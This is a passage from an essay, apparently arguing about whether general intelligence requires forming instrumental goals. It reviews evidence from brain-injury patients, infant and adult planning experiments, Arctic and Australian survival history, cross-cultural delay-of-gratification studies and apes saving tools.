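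Chen and colleagues argue against the view that intelligence needs a body by pointing out that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio. The alien is a poor example of intelligence without self-initiation or goals, even if it spoke only when spoken to. Most of us would assume that it had a life when the radio was off, and nobody listening could tell whether it had goals. Maudlin says that inferring intelligence from behaviour is more plausible for a living being, even one made of silicon, because it presumably evolved somewhat as we did. If we somehow learned that the alien had never done anything except answer, it would differ from the oracle only in taking longer to reply.

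### Good test scores and unfinished errands

Brain injuries separate abilities less neatly than thought experiments do, but they provide real cases. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with head injuries that affected the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage.

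The researchers then gave the patients two tests of fairly simple, open-ended tasks, over 15 to 30 minutes. In Multiple Errands, the patients had to do things like buying a brown loaf in a shopping street, while keeping to rules such as spending as little money as possible. In Six Elements, they had six tasks on a desk and had to attempt every one. They knew there wasn't time to finish them all, and they had no cue for when to switch. All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests and typically spent too long on one task.

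*Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* recounts that patients with frontal damage understood what they had to do and could say they were aiming to switch between the tasks, but still switched less often than healthy people. Shallice and Burgess could rule out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions but failed to reactivate them later, when nothing in front of them reminded them.

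Three patients is a small sample, but later studies found similar results. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* reports that an easier version of the errands distinguished neurological patients from healthy people even after adjusting for IQ. In *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, Shallice and Cipolotti describe an experiment by Volle and colleagues in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, with a stopwatch available. The eight patients with damage to the foremost part of the frontal lobes pressed it about every 48 seconds, compared with every 32 seconds for the others.

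This is less damaging to step 1 than it first appears. The patients could form an instrumental goal ("now I should leave this and start the next one") but failed to act on it in time. They could still work out the means to an end, though they had lost something else that every errand needs.

Other patients come closer to having lost the ability to form instrumental goals. In the Hayling test, a person hears a sentence without its last word, such as one about a ship that sank very close to something, and has to supply a word that does *not* fit, such as "banana". The fitting word comes to mind first and is hard to suppress. After a few rounds, healthy people tend to start looking round the room and picking an object before the next sentence begins. Nobody suggests this to them, and having a word ready is useful only for the task, so they have formed an instrumental goal. When Burgess and Shallice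 tested 91 patients, those with damage towards the front of the brain gave far fewer answers of this kind and had more than double the error score of healthy people. In a later study of 44 patients with frontal damage, lower scores on reasoning tests did not fully explain the failure.

Shallice and Cipolotti also describe an architect who had an IQ of 125 after surgeons removed a tumour from the right side of his frontal lobes. He kept his basic professional skills but could not work effectively as an architect. According to Goel and Grafman, who studied him, he could develop an idea in more detail but could not move from it to a different kind of idea.

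If a high IQ score is enough for general intelligence, the architect is evidence against step 1, because he scored highly and was bad at finding new approaches. But most people who hired him would conclude that the test had failed to measure something. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* gives a possible reason, which is that standard tests rarely require anyone to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. His loss was also partial. Someone who does well on reasoning puzzles can presumably still solve one part of a puzzle in order to reach the next, so he, like the other patients, is not an example of a generally intelligent person who forms no instrumental goals at all.

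### Patients who wait for a prompt

Some patients closely resemble the oracle. In a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation, people almost stop moving, speaking and even thinking on their own, but outside prompting temporarily reverses this. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. When nobody engaged him, he didn't talk or start anything. When they asked him directly, he said his mind was completely empty.

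Fifteen months after the overdose, LD scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns on which the average is 100. By 36 months he was choosing films and going shopping regularly, and his score for loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent. But his Raven's score was now 92, so his reasoning had not improved with his initiative, and he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

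LD's memory was poor and his verbal scores were 79 and then 84, so he is not a clear case of preserved intelligence. Riveros and colleagues cite clearer ones. One patient, with damage to the lower part of the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, lost initiative but had no planning disorder. Another, with damage to the upper part, had a planning disorder but kept his initiative. They add that doctors have described very few patients like these. Milder apathy is common, and *Neurocognitive Psychiatric and Neuropsychological Alterations in Parkinson's Disease* reports it in about a third of people with Parkinson's. But those patients are also more likely to develop dementia, so they are poor evidence that thinking survives the loss of initiative.

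The few clean cases support Chen and colleagues on self-initiation. A person can lose most of it and still reason well when someone else prompts them to start. But drive also seems to matter after the start. Four months after his overdose, LD had so little initiative that the examiners could complete only part of their tests. Shallice and Cipolotti report that patients with damage to the upper middle part of the frontal lobes are slow even to respond to a signal. In one task they took 821 milliseconds, compared with 607 for healthy people. Human thinking apparently needs something to keep it going, much as it needs oxygen. This is the sort of necessary condition Conner had in mind, but it applies to human brains, and a machine may not need it.

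## Experiments on how people plan

Babies begin to use one object to get another before they can talk. Psychologists test this by putting a toy on the far end of a cloth, out of the baby's reach, and seeing whether the baby pulls the near end to bring the toy closer. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) collect the ages at which babies succeeded in earlier experiments where the toy was also out of sight. Seven-month-olds learned to pull the cloth after training, and could also learn to push a button that made a shelf fall and brought a toy within reach. In the psychologist Peter Willatts's studies, babies pulled the cloth without training by eight months.

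*The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984) reports two experiments on whether babies pull a cloth deliberately to get the toy on it, since they pull at cloths anyway and the toy may come as a surprise. Nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a new toy rather than a familiar one, while six-month-olds chose at random. When a barrier was in the way, nine-month-olds removed it and then fetched the toy. They ignored the support if the toy wasn't on it, so they weren't just fond of pulling things. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, had denied that babies of this age understand how a support carries what lies on it. The paper suggests that earlier studies underestimated the babies because they used an unsuitable test.

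Babies therefore seem to start using a cloth deliberately between seven and nine months. That age applies only to cloths, which they have handled since birth, and they may have learned at home that a blanket moves whatever is on it. If so, they would still be forming an instrumental goal, but a less impressive one.

### Subgoals and the cost of thinking

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose that people choose subgoals by weighing the quality of a plan against the effort of making it. They introduce the theory with an errand like this one. A woman leaving her office has to post a letter. She has never walked from there to the post office, but she knows the way to the café where she stops every morning, and she can easily work out the rest of the route from the café. Going there first makes her walk a little longer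 but much easier to plan.

In the theory, the value of heading from a place *s* to a place *z* is

R(s, z) = −(expected number of steps) − (expected planning time)

Planning time is the amount of work that a search procedure does before it finds a route, and one unit of it counts the same as one step. The value of being at *s*, with the rest of the journey still to come, is

V(s) = the largest available value of R(s, z) + V(z)

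Here *z* can be any subgoal or the final goal itself, and V is zero at the final goal.

Suppose the direct route to the post office is 10 blocks long and takes 30 units of thought to work out. Its value is −10 − 30 = −40. The café is 6 blocks away and the way there takes only 2 units of thought, so that part is worth −6 − 2 = −8. The route from the café to the post office is 7 blocks long and takes 8 units of thought, so it is worth −7 − 8 = −15. The total is −23, so she should make the café her subgoal, although it adds 3 blocks to her walk. If a colleague had described the direct route to her that morning, planning it might take only 5 units of thought. Its value would then be −15, and she should go straight to the post office.

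The theory also assumes that people use the same set of subgoals for all the trips they might make in a place. The value of the set is the average of V over those trips, so a good subgoal helps with many of them.

Subgoals help a planner only if its search method needs much more computation as the route gets longer. Correa and colleagues show that a search which wanders at random takes longer with a subgoal, because it would probably have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

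To test the theory, they had people learn a network of eight places, shown on a screen as icons in a circle. Participants could see only the connections from the icon they were on, except after every four trips, when they saw the whole network. They made 60 trips. Half of these were short, which kept people from remembering a place merely because they had visited it often. Then they answered questions about ten trips, such as which place they would visit along the way and which they would set as a subgoal. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 had found reasonably short routes and stayed in the analysis. Together they covered 30 networks.

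The best version of the theory assumed that people search one step ahead, then start again and search two steps ahead, then three. It predicted their answers better than two rival theories in which people divide a network into regions, but not as well as a simple rule that favours the place on the largest share of the shortest routes. In a town with one bridge, that place would probably be the bridge. The rule and the theory mostly pick the same places, so people may use something like the rule as a shortcut. Nobody knows how they would do so, since applying it exactly means finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and Correa and colleagues doubt that their participants did that.

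The answers were only loosely connected with what people had done. When a trip had several equally short routes, 75.3 per cent of the routes participants took passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The questions came minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the connection.

A more serious problem with using this experiment as evidence for step 2 of the argument, the claim that humans form instrumental goals in many kinds of setting, is that the experimenters suggested setting subgoals. They explained what a subgoal is in the tutorial, and in a message during the trips they told participants that setting subgoals might help. Participants still chose the subgoals themselves, so the study is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they set them unprompted.

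### Leaving things out

People also save effort by ignoring most of the situation. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, compare this to the difference between a cycling map and a road map of the same town. Older theories of problem solving, including Newell and Simon's, usually gave the solver a complete description of the task and looked for ways to reduce the search. Ho and colleagues think people also simplify the description.

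Their formula subtracts the size of the simplified picture from the usefulness of the plan that it leads to:

value of a picture = (how well its plan works in the real situation) − (number of things in the picture)

The plan has to work in the real situation because a mental picture can make a bad plan look good. Someone who wants to pull a coffee table across the room can plan this easily if he forgets about the couch behind him, but he will fall over it. In their mazes, Ho and colleagues counted one unit against a plan for each step and one for each obstacle in the picture. An obstacle was therefore worth including only if thinking about it saved more than one step.

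In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. To test whether people were just noticing whatever lay near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. Another 78 people went through these mazes and then had to say which of two obstacles had been there. The theory predicted which obstacles they would remember, including the distant ones.

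Two more groups saw the same displays without having to plan. One looked at the patterns for as long as an earlier participant had, while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. These groups' memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered, so planning itself had affected which obstacles people attended to. The results also supported the theory in a version where obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, which recorded what people looked at during planning.

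However, the theory doesn't explain how people could find the best picture without doing more work than it saves. Ho and colleagues found it by solving the maze for every combination of obstacles. Seven obstacles allow 128 combinations, so a person who did this would work much harder than one who simply looked at the whole maze. They say that their procedure does not describe what happens in people's heads, and leave that question to later research. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer. Instead of choosing a picture beforehand, the planner in their model starts imagining what will happen, looks where the imagined events are leading, and adds an object when it turns out to matter. The model makes useful predictions while taking in only a small part of the scene.

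The screen showed everything that mattered in the mazes, so unlike the woman who needed a bicycle pump, the participants only had to decide what to ignore.

### Looking further ahead

Practice increases how far ahead people look, at least in one board game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a relative of noughts and crosses in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a line. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

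Nobody can observe how many moves a player considers, so researchers built a computer model of a player and adjusted it to match a particular person's choices as closely as possible. The model quickly scores a position from features such as three pieces in a row, then searches the most promising continuations. It also misses some features at random, as people do. When 30 observers who knew the game watched sequences of moves and guessed whether people or the model had made them, they were right only 55.4 per cent of the time.

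Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. The depth of search in the best-fitting model rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move overall. The participants also overlooked fewer features of the board. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The same pattern appeared in 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games.

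The absolute estimates of depth are less reliable. The model fits best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. The estimate is high partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop sooner, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice.

Another experiment limited the time for each move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds. With more time, players searched deeper but did not play any better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. Deeper search is therefore not always a sign of better planning.

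*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in an old dispute over whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may work together. Stronger players were also better at reconstructing the important features of a position from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that someone who recognises these features quickly has time to examine more positions.

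The "experts" in this study had played for five sessions, or about a hundred games, and even the beginners had played a few games before anyone could estimate their depth. People may think quite differently about a game that is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares an "Intuitive Gamer" model with an "Expert Gamer" that searches about five moves deep and takes its search settings from the four-in-a-row players. As the title indicates, the paper favours the view that people reason about unfamiliar games through quick, shallow simulation. If that is right, people plan deeply only after some practice in a setting. This matters for step 2, because someone who moves between many kinds of setting will often be a beginner.

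### Stopping at a loss

Some of the ways people shorten their search cost them money. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a task with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to plan a sequence of two to eight moves that would earn as much as possible. The number of possible sequences rose from 4 for two moves to 256 for eight.

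Some moves brought a large loss. In one group this loss was 140, and an equally good sequence always avoided it, so refusing to think beyond it did no harm. In the other two groups the loss was 100 or 70, and the best sequence sometimes went through it to a reward of 140, so refusing to think beyond it led to worse results. Yet all three groups stopped thinking ahead after a large loss to about the same extent. Huys and colleagues estimated that 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. The volunteers also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this did not explain the result.

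Participants could overcome their reluctance to accept a loss for a larger gain, but not reliably when they had more to think about. With three moves to plan, they accepted the loss and collected the reward that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the reward.

Another result from this study bears more directly on instrumental goals. One move lost the volunteers 20 but led to a box from which the large reward was one move away. When they had at least two moves left, they made this move 90 per cent of the time, as they should have. When they had only one move left, they could no longer reach the reward, and the other button would have earned them 20, but they still chose the losing move about 40 per cent of the time. The box was attractive only as a step toward the reward, so volunteers who chose it when the reward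 was out of reach were not treating it as a means.

People may not stop at losses in all their planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues included in their model a rule for abandoning unpromising lines of play, but after comparing the model with 22 alternatives, they listed only the quick judgement of positions, the search and the lapses of attention as essential. Their rule also depended on how poor a position looked, and the board game had no sudden fines.

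### From intention to action

A person can make a good plan and still not carry it out. People who intend to do something are much more likely to do it, and McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. This link once made psychologists fairly optimistic that people would follow through, but intention may not cause the behaviour. A man who runs every week, for example, intends to run next week and probably will, and his habit may explain both. If so, persuading his neighbour to intend to run might not make the neighbour do it.

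Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined the results of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. In studies of this kind, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment that strengthens an intention or to a comparison group, then observe what both groups do. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent. Both figures would be 50 per cent if the treatments had no effect.

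In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) report a correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behaviour across 465 studies. The correlation fell to 0.22 in the 239 studies that took account of people's earlier behaviour, which suggests that habit explains part of it. They also conclude from experiments that medium-sized changes in intention produce small changes in behaviour.

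One remedy is to decide in advance when and where to act. Instead of "I intend to exercise more", a person resolves, "If I leave the office before six, I will go to the pool." Psychologists call such an if-then plan an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that a cue in the situation then triggers the action, so the person doesn't have to remember or decide again. Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of the method, with more than 8,000 participants, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The method improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, beyond any effect of having the goal.

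That is larger than the 0.36 in Webb and Sheeran's review, but the two reviews cover different experiments. One measures the effect of strengthening an intention and the other the effect of adding a plan to it, so the difference does not show that if-then plans close the gap between intention and action. The 2006 average may also overstate the effect for any particular goal. The comparison does suggest that many people who want a result fail because they have no definite moment to act. The patients with frontal damage who knew that they should move on to the next errand, and didn't, had a severe form of this problem.

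The success of if-then plans also raises a difficulty for step 2, because it is evidence that people often don't form useful intermediate goals. Deciding to go to the pool after work is itself an instrumental goal, and a rather obvious one for somebody who wants to exercise. If people usually formed such goals on their own, it would make little difference when an experimenter told them to.

### Whether the limits refute the premise

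A defender of step 2 can say that people stop planning when more thought would take more effort than it was worth, so a shallow plan may be the right one. This is plausible for many problems. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which a player has to collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some of them, always going to the nearest gem works and planning eight gems ahead would waste effort, but in others the same rule leads to a dead end.

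The evidence on subgoals and simplified pictures fits this defence fairly well. But the fit would be worthless if researchers could decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing the results, since they could then explain any mistake as a sensible way to save effort. Correa and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by announcing beforehand that they would test the step-by-step version of their theory against one of its rivals. Ho and colleagues also registered predictions in advance.

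The refusal to think beyond a large loss fits less well. An economical planner would have looked past the loss more often in the groups where doing so improved results more, but the volunteers didn't. In the task, stopping at a large loss was a mistake for two of the three groups. It may still be a good rule over a lifetime, because working out when to break it may take more thought than it saves, but an experiment with six boxes cannot establish whether this is true.

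Failing to act on an intention doesn't save planning effort. A man who resolves to go swimming but spends the evening on the sofa has already done the planning, so he avoids only the swim. If he still wants to be fit, he has failed to pursue his own goal.

These results are consistent with step 2, which says that humans form instrumental goals in many kinds of setting, but not that they form all the useful ones or carry them out. Even the volunteers who avoided the loss of 70 were choosing moves for the sake of later ones. The limits do matter when humans are used as a standard, because a machine that stopped planning at the first large loss, or carried on toward a box that no longer led anywhere, would be making mistakes that people also make.

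The laboratory evidence gives weaker support to the phrase "many kinds of setting". The adults who planned in these experiments did so with eight icons, a maze, a board or six boxes, all on a screen, with fixed rules and a goal that the experimenters had set. The phone app used the same board game with better graphics. Wei Ji Ma, a researcher on the four-in-a-row study, says in a New York University press release, republished by Medical Xpress (2023), that it is crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. Finding out how widely people form instrumental goals requires looking at what they do when nobody has defined the task for them.

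## Human planning across environments and cultures

By about 5,000 years ago, people lived in almost every land habitat on Earth except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania. Even the most widespread birds and non-human mammals have much smaller ranges. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) trace this human expansion in *The cultural niche*. People left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. On the way, tropical foragers had to learn to live on a treeless steppe where the temperature could stay at −20 °C for months.

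A species can live all over the world without planning. Cyanobacteria are abundant worldwide, and *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* notes that these microbes have nothing like general intelligence. In humans, according to Boyd and colleagues, genetic change explains only a small part of the ability to live in so many places. Most of the rest comes from tools, knowledge and social arrangements. People in the Arctic, for example, have to sew coats because they don't grow fur as polar bears do.

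### One species, many ways of living

Ecologists usually distinguish generalists, which eat many things and live in many places, from specialists, which have narrower diets and habitats. Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart call *Homo sapiens* a "generalist specialist" because the species is made up of populations specialised for different environments, such as mountain rainforest foragers and Arctic mammoth hunters. In their review of the evidence, described in the Max Planck Society's *Homo sapiens' secret of success* (2018), they found that Neanderthals and other extinct relatives mostly kept to mixtures of forest and grassland, while our species was moving into rainforests and the far north by at least 45,000 years ago.

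Roberts and Stewart say their proposal is hypothetical and that signs of other human species in extreme environments could refute it. According to Discover's *The Generalist Specialist*, new finds will probably change Roberts and Stewart's map of who lived where. The dates for our own species are changing too. Until recently, the oldest secure evidence of people living in Africa's wet tropical forests was about 18,000 years old, but *Humans in Africa’s wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago* reports a far older site in Côte d'Ivoire.

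In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in Africa had become more flexible or had merely followed the climate. They collected 479 dated traces of human occupation from the past 120,000 years and fitted two statistical models. One assumed that people had always tolerated the same conditions and spread only when the climate brought those conditions to new places. The other allowed their tolerance to change. Because recent sites are more likely to survive, they drew 100 samples spread evenly over time. The model with changing tolerance did clearly better in 91 of them. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used both forests and deserts. Hallett and colleagues doubt that one invention or a sudden gain in intelligence made the later spread beyond Africa possible, and say the cause of the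 change is still unknown.

This is good evidence that humans as a species can cope with many environments, but much weaker evidence that any one person can. A mammoth hunter in Siberia never had to find food in a rainforest. A species could live everywhere even if each member could cope only with the place where they grew up.

### What it took to catch a seal

The Central Inuit of northern Canada lived mainly on seals in winter, catching them at the breathing holes the animals keep open in the sea ice. Boyd and colleagues describe the work in detail, and the steps are easiest to understand by working backwards from the meal.

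To eat in January, a hunter had to spear a seal when it came up for air at its breathing hole. He couldn't see it coming, so he covered most of the hole with snow and tethered a bit of down over the gap. The down moved when the seal arrived. He needed a harpoon with a detachable head on a strong line of braided sinew to hold the seal after he struck it. He also needed a caribou-skin parka and several layers of footwear, because he had to stand motionless, sometimes for hours, in a month when the average temperature was between −25 and −35 °C.

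The Inuit had to kill caribou in autumn, the only time the fur is the right thickness for clothing, months before they needed the clothes. Hunting caribou took a bow powerful enough to work from a distance, but they had no suitable wood, only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short, wide bows and lashed a web of sinew to the back to stop them breaking. After the hunt, they had to scrape and stretch the hides, twist more sinew into thread, and sew waterproof seams with a fine bone needle.

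Someone who mends a bow in August to eat in January is pursuing an instrumental goal several steps removed from the end. Each hunter had learned this chain from earlier generations, along with nearly everything else he needed, just as the woman who wanted a pump had learned that pumps fix flat tyres. But he still had to form some goals of his own on the day. For example, he smelled each hole to check that seals were using it, and if they weren't, he had to find another.

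### Stranded explorers

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being marooned on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. They doubt that anyone could work out alone how to survive there. They are arguing against the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who credit the spread of humans to "improvisational intelligence", an ability to solve new problems within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect. The three accept that people also learn from one another, but mainly as an easy way of sharing what somebody has worked out.

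Intelligent people with time and a strong motive cannot always improvise a way to live in an unfamiliar place. Many stranded explorers with all these advantages have died where the local people lived well. Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, with a large library and food for three years. Everyone died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, although the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, had lived there for centuries. The comparison is not quite fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men and the Inuit lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed so many people in one place.

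In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross Australia from south to north. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how he and three companions left their base at Cooper's Creek with twelve weeks of supplies and reached the northern coast eight weeks later. One died on the way back. Burke, William Wills and John King returned to the base in April 1861, on the same day that their support party had left it.

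The three men tried to reach a cattle station to the south but had to turn back. They failed to trap birds and rats, and never learned to catch the fish that the local Yantruwanta people gave them. They copied the Yantruwanta in making bread from a fern called nardoo. They ate what seemed to be enough but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. Nardoo is poisonous unless prepared correctly. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, it needs soaking, and eating it untreated deprived the men of vitamin B1. Henrich and McElreath conclude that intelligence, training and equipment could not replace what the Yantruwanta had learned from their elders.

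King survived, and in *Narrative of John King* he says that Burke and Wills visited a Yantruwanta camp to find out how nardoo grew. Their hosts fed them well, but the two men couldn't explain what they wanted to know. Later, when a group arrived with nets full of cooked fish, Burke knocked the nets from their hands and ordered King to fire. According to King, Burke feared that if he became too friendly they would always be in his camp. Burke's treatment of people who could have taught him contributed to the disaster, as did bad luck and exhaustion.

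The history of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is stronger evidence, because they were living in their own environment. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, most knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but didn't know how to make them. For about forty years they couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled nearby streams. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make these tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted immediately. They had a strong reason to want a kayak, had plenty of time to design one, and knew that it was possible.

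### Why copying isn't enough

Copying saves people the trouble of learning for themselves, as when one person tests the mushrooms and everyone else avoids the poisonous ones. Henrich and McElreath explain a surprising result by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which shows that this saving doesn't by itself make a population better off.

Suppose that knowing the right way to prepare a plant is worth 10 units, and finding it out by trial and error uses up 4, leaving 6. A copier avoids that loss and gets 10 if the method still suits local conditions, or 0 if it is out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have tested the method recently, so they average nearly 10 and copying spreads. As copiers become more common, they more often copy other copiers, who have not checked whether the method still works. Copying stops spreading when a copied method works only 60 per cent of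 the time, because copiers then average 6 units (0.6 × 10), the same as people who learn for themselves. Everyone is then no better off than if nobody copied.

Boyd and Richerson found two solutions to this problem. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard, or they can improve what they copy and pass on the improvement, so that later generations start with a better bow than anyone could design from scratch. Both solutions still require somebody to work things out, which supports the case for individual intelligence, but they require less of this than one might think. An Inuit hunter could copy the shape of the best bow in his village and the sinew plait used by the best hunter in the next village, and end up with a better bow than either without inventing anything.

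The kayak keel came from a mix of deliberate work and luck. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it swung off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. Then he fastened a partly submerged board to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger men made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Reimer had formed an instrumental goal, keeping the kayak on course so that he could shoot, and tried different ways to reach it. The younger men adopted his goal but found the solution by accident.

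People sometimes follow a useful practice without aiming at its benefit. Boyd and colleagues suggest that chilli peppers protected people in the Americas from germs in meat, though the people who ate them didn't know this and had simply learned to enjoy the burning. Children also copy steps that visibly do nothing when an adult shows them how to open a puzzle box, while chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and get the reward more efficiently. On that task, chimpanzees look more like agents choosing means to an end than children do.

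### Learning from others as a means

A defender of individual planning can reply that asking someone who knows is itself an instrumental goal that the individual chooses, and often the best one available. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island, starting in 1903. According to Boyd and colleagues, he sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive a dog sled. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage, and he later used the same skills in the race to the South Pole.

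King did something similar with less preparation. He survived by making himself welcome to people who knew how to live in the desert, which he never learned to do himself. Henrich and McElreath say that he wandered off, delirious, until the Yantruwanta rescued him, but in his own account he tracked them by their footprints and shot crows and hawks on the way. When they grew tired of him and made signs that he should leave, he pretended not to understand. He gave them birds, and washed and treated a woman's sore arm, after which she and her husband fed him morning and night. He told this to the leader of the relief party and may have wanted to look good, but he did live with the Yantruwanta until the party came.

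This reply works for Amundsen and King, but not for the Netsilik, who never chose the Arctic way of life as a means to anything. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that dependence on culture lengthened human childhood. Much of what a child learns in those years comes from adults who, in many societies, discourage questions and rarely give reasons. Most of the learning is over by the time a person is old enough to decide whom to learn from.

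Step 2 of the argument is only that humans *form* instrumental goals in many kinds of setting, and Burke's party did so until the end. They tried traps, searched for the plant and looked for people who could help. Their goals were sensible given what they believed, but they didn't know enough about the desert. Their case is therefore evidence against the stronger claim that an individual can *achieve* goals almost anywhere. That ability belongs largely to groups, so using the human range as evidence of what one human mind can do credits that mind with the work of many others.

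### Waiting in Cameroon and Germany

The stranded explorers were European men, and psychologists have studied a similarly narrow range of people. In *The Neglected 95%* (2008), Jeffrey Arnett examined six leading American psychology journals and found that 96 per cent of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, and 68 per cent from the United States. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan point out in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) that those countries had only about 12 per cent of the world's population. We therefore can't assume that results about subgoals and mazes hold for everyone, though they may.

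The ability to wait for a later reward is one of the easier ones to compare across cultures. *Waiting for the Second Treat* (Bettina Lamm, Heidi Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of giving the "marshmallow test" to four-year-olds from 125 middle-class German families and 76 Nso farming families in Cameroon. Each child could eat one treat at once, or leave it alone for ten minutes and get a second. The Nso children got a local doughnut and the German children got sweets. About 70 per cent of the Nso children waited, compared with 28 per cent of the German children. Many German children fidgeted or sang to distract themselves, while the Nso children mostly sat quietly, and a few fell asleep.

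Lamm and colleagues link the result to upbringing. Nso mothers expected more obedience and self-control, while the German mothers gave more weight to their children's own wishes. This makes the result harder to interpret. The Nso children may have waited because they had learned to do what adults want, rather than to get the second doughnut, in which case the test measured obedience in Cameroon and patience in Germany.

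In *Cultures Crossing* (2022), Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues found that custom affects how long children wait for a reward, even within the same test. Japanese children, who are used to waiting until everyone has been served, typically waited about 15 minutes for food but less than 5 for a wrapped gift. Children in the United States, who are used to waiting to open presents, waited longer for the gift than for food. Testing only with food would have made the Japanese children seem more patient.

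In both studies, the children from outside the West waited longer for food than the Western children, so neither study supports the idea that planning for later is peculiar to Western samples. But the tests covered only part of planning, because an adult told the children exactly how to get the second treat and they only had to stick to the plan. Central Inuit hunting is better evidence that people outside the laboratory also organise long chains of steps toward a goal, although it is hard to separate what one person worked out from what everybody knew.

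### Apes with tools and ravens with tokens

Step 3 of the argument is that nothing else known forms instrumental goals as widely as humans do. Two experiments with animals give some reason to doubt this. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. The apes then found the apparatus blocked, but could choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After a few minutes they had to go to a waiting room, and a keeper removed any tools they had left behind. An hour later they could return, and could get the grapes if they brought a suitable tool back with them.

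The apes took suitable tools, kept them and brought them back more often than chance would explain. One orangutan and one bonobo also did this after a 14-hour overnight gap. In a control experiment, the apparatus was missing when the apes returned, and they got food just for bringing the right tool. They brought it less often than in the earlier tests, which suggests that in those tests they had been thinking of its use.

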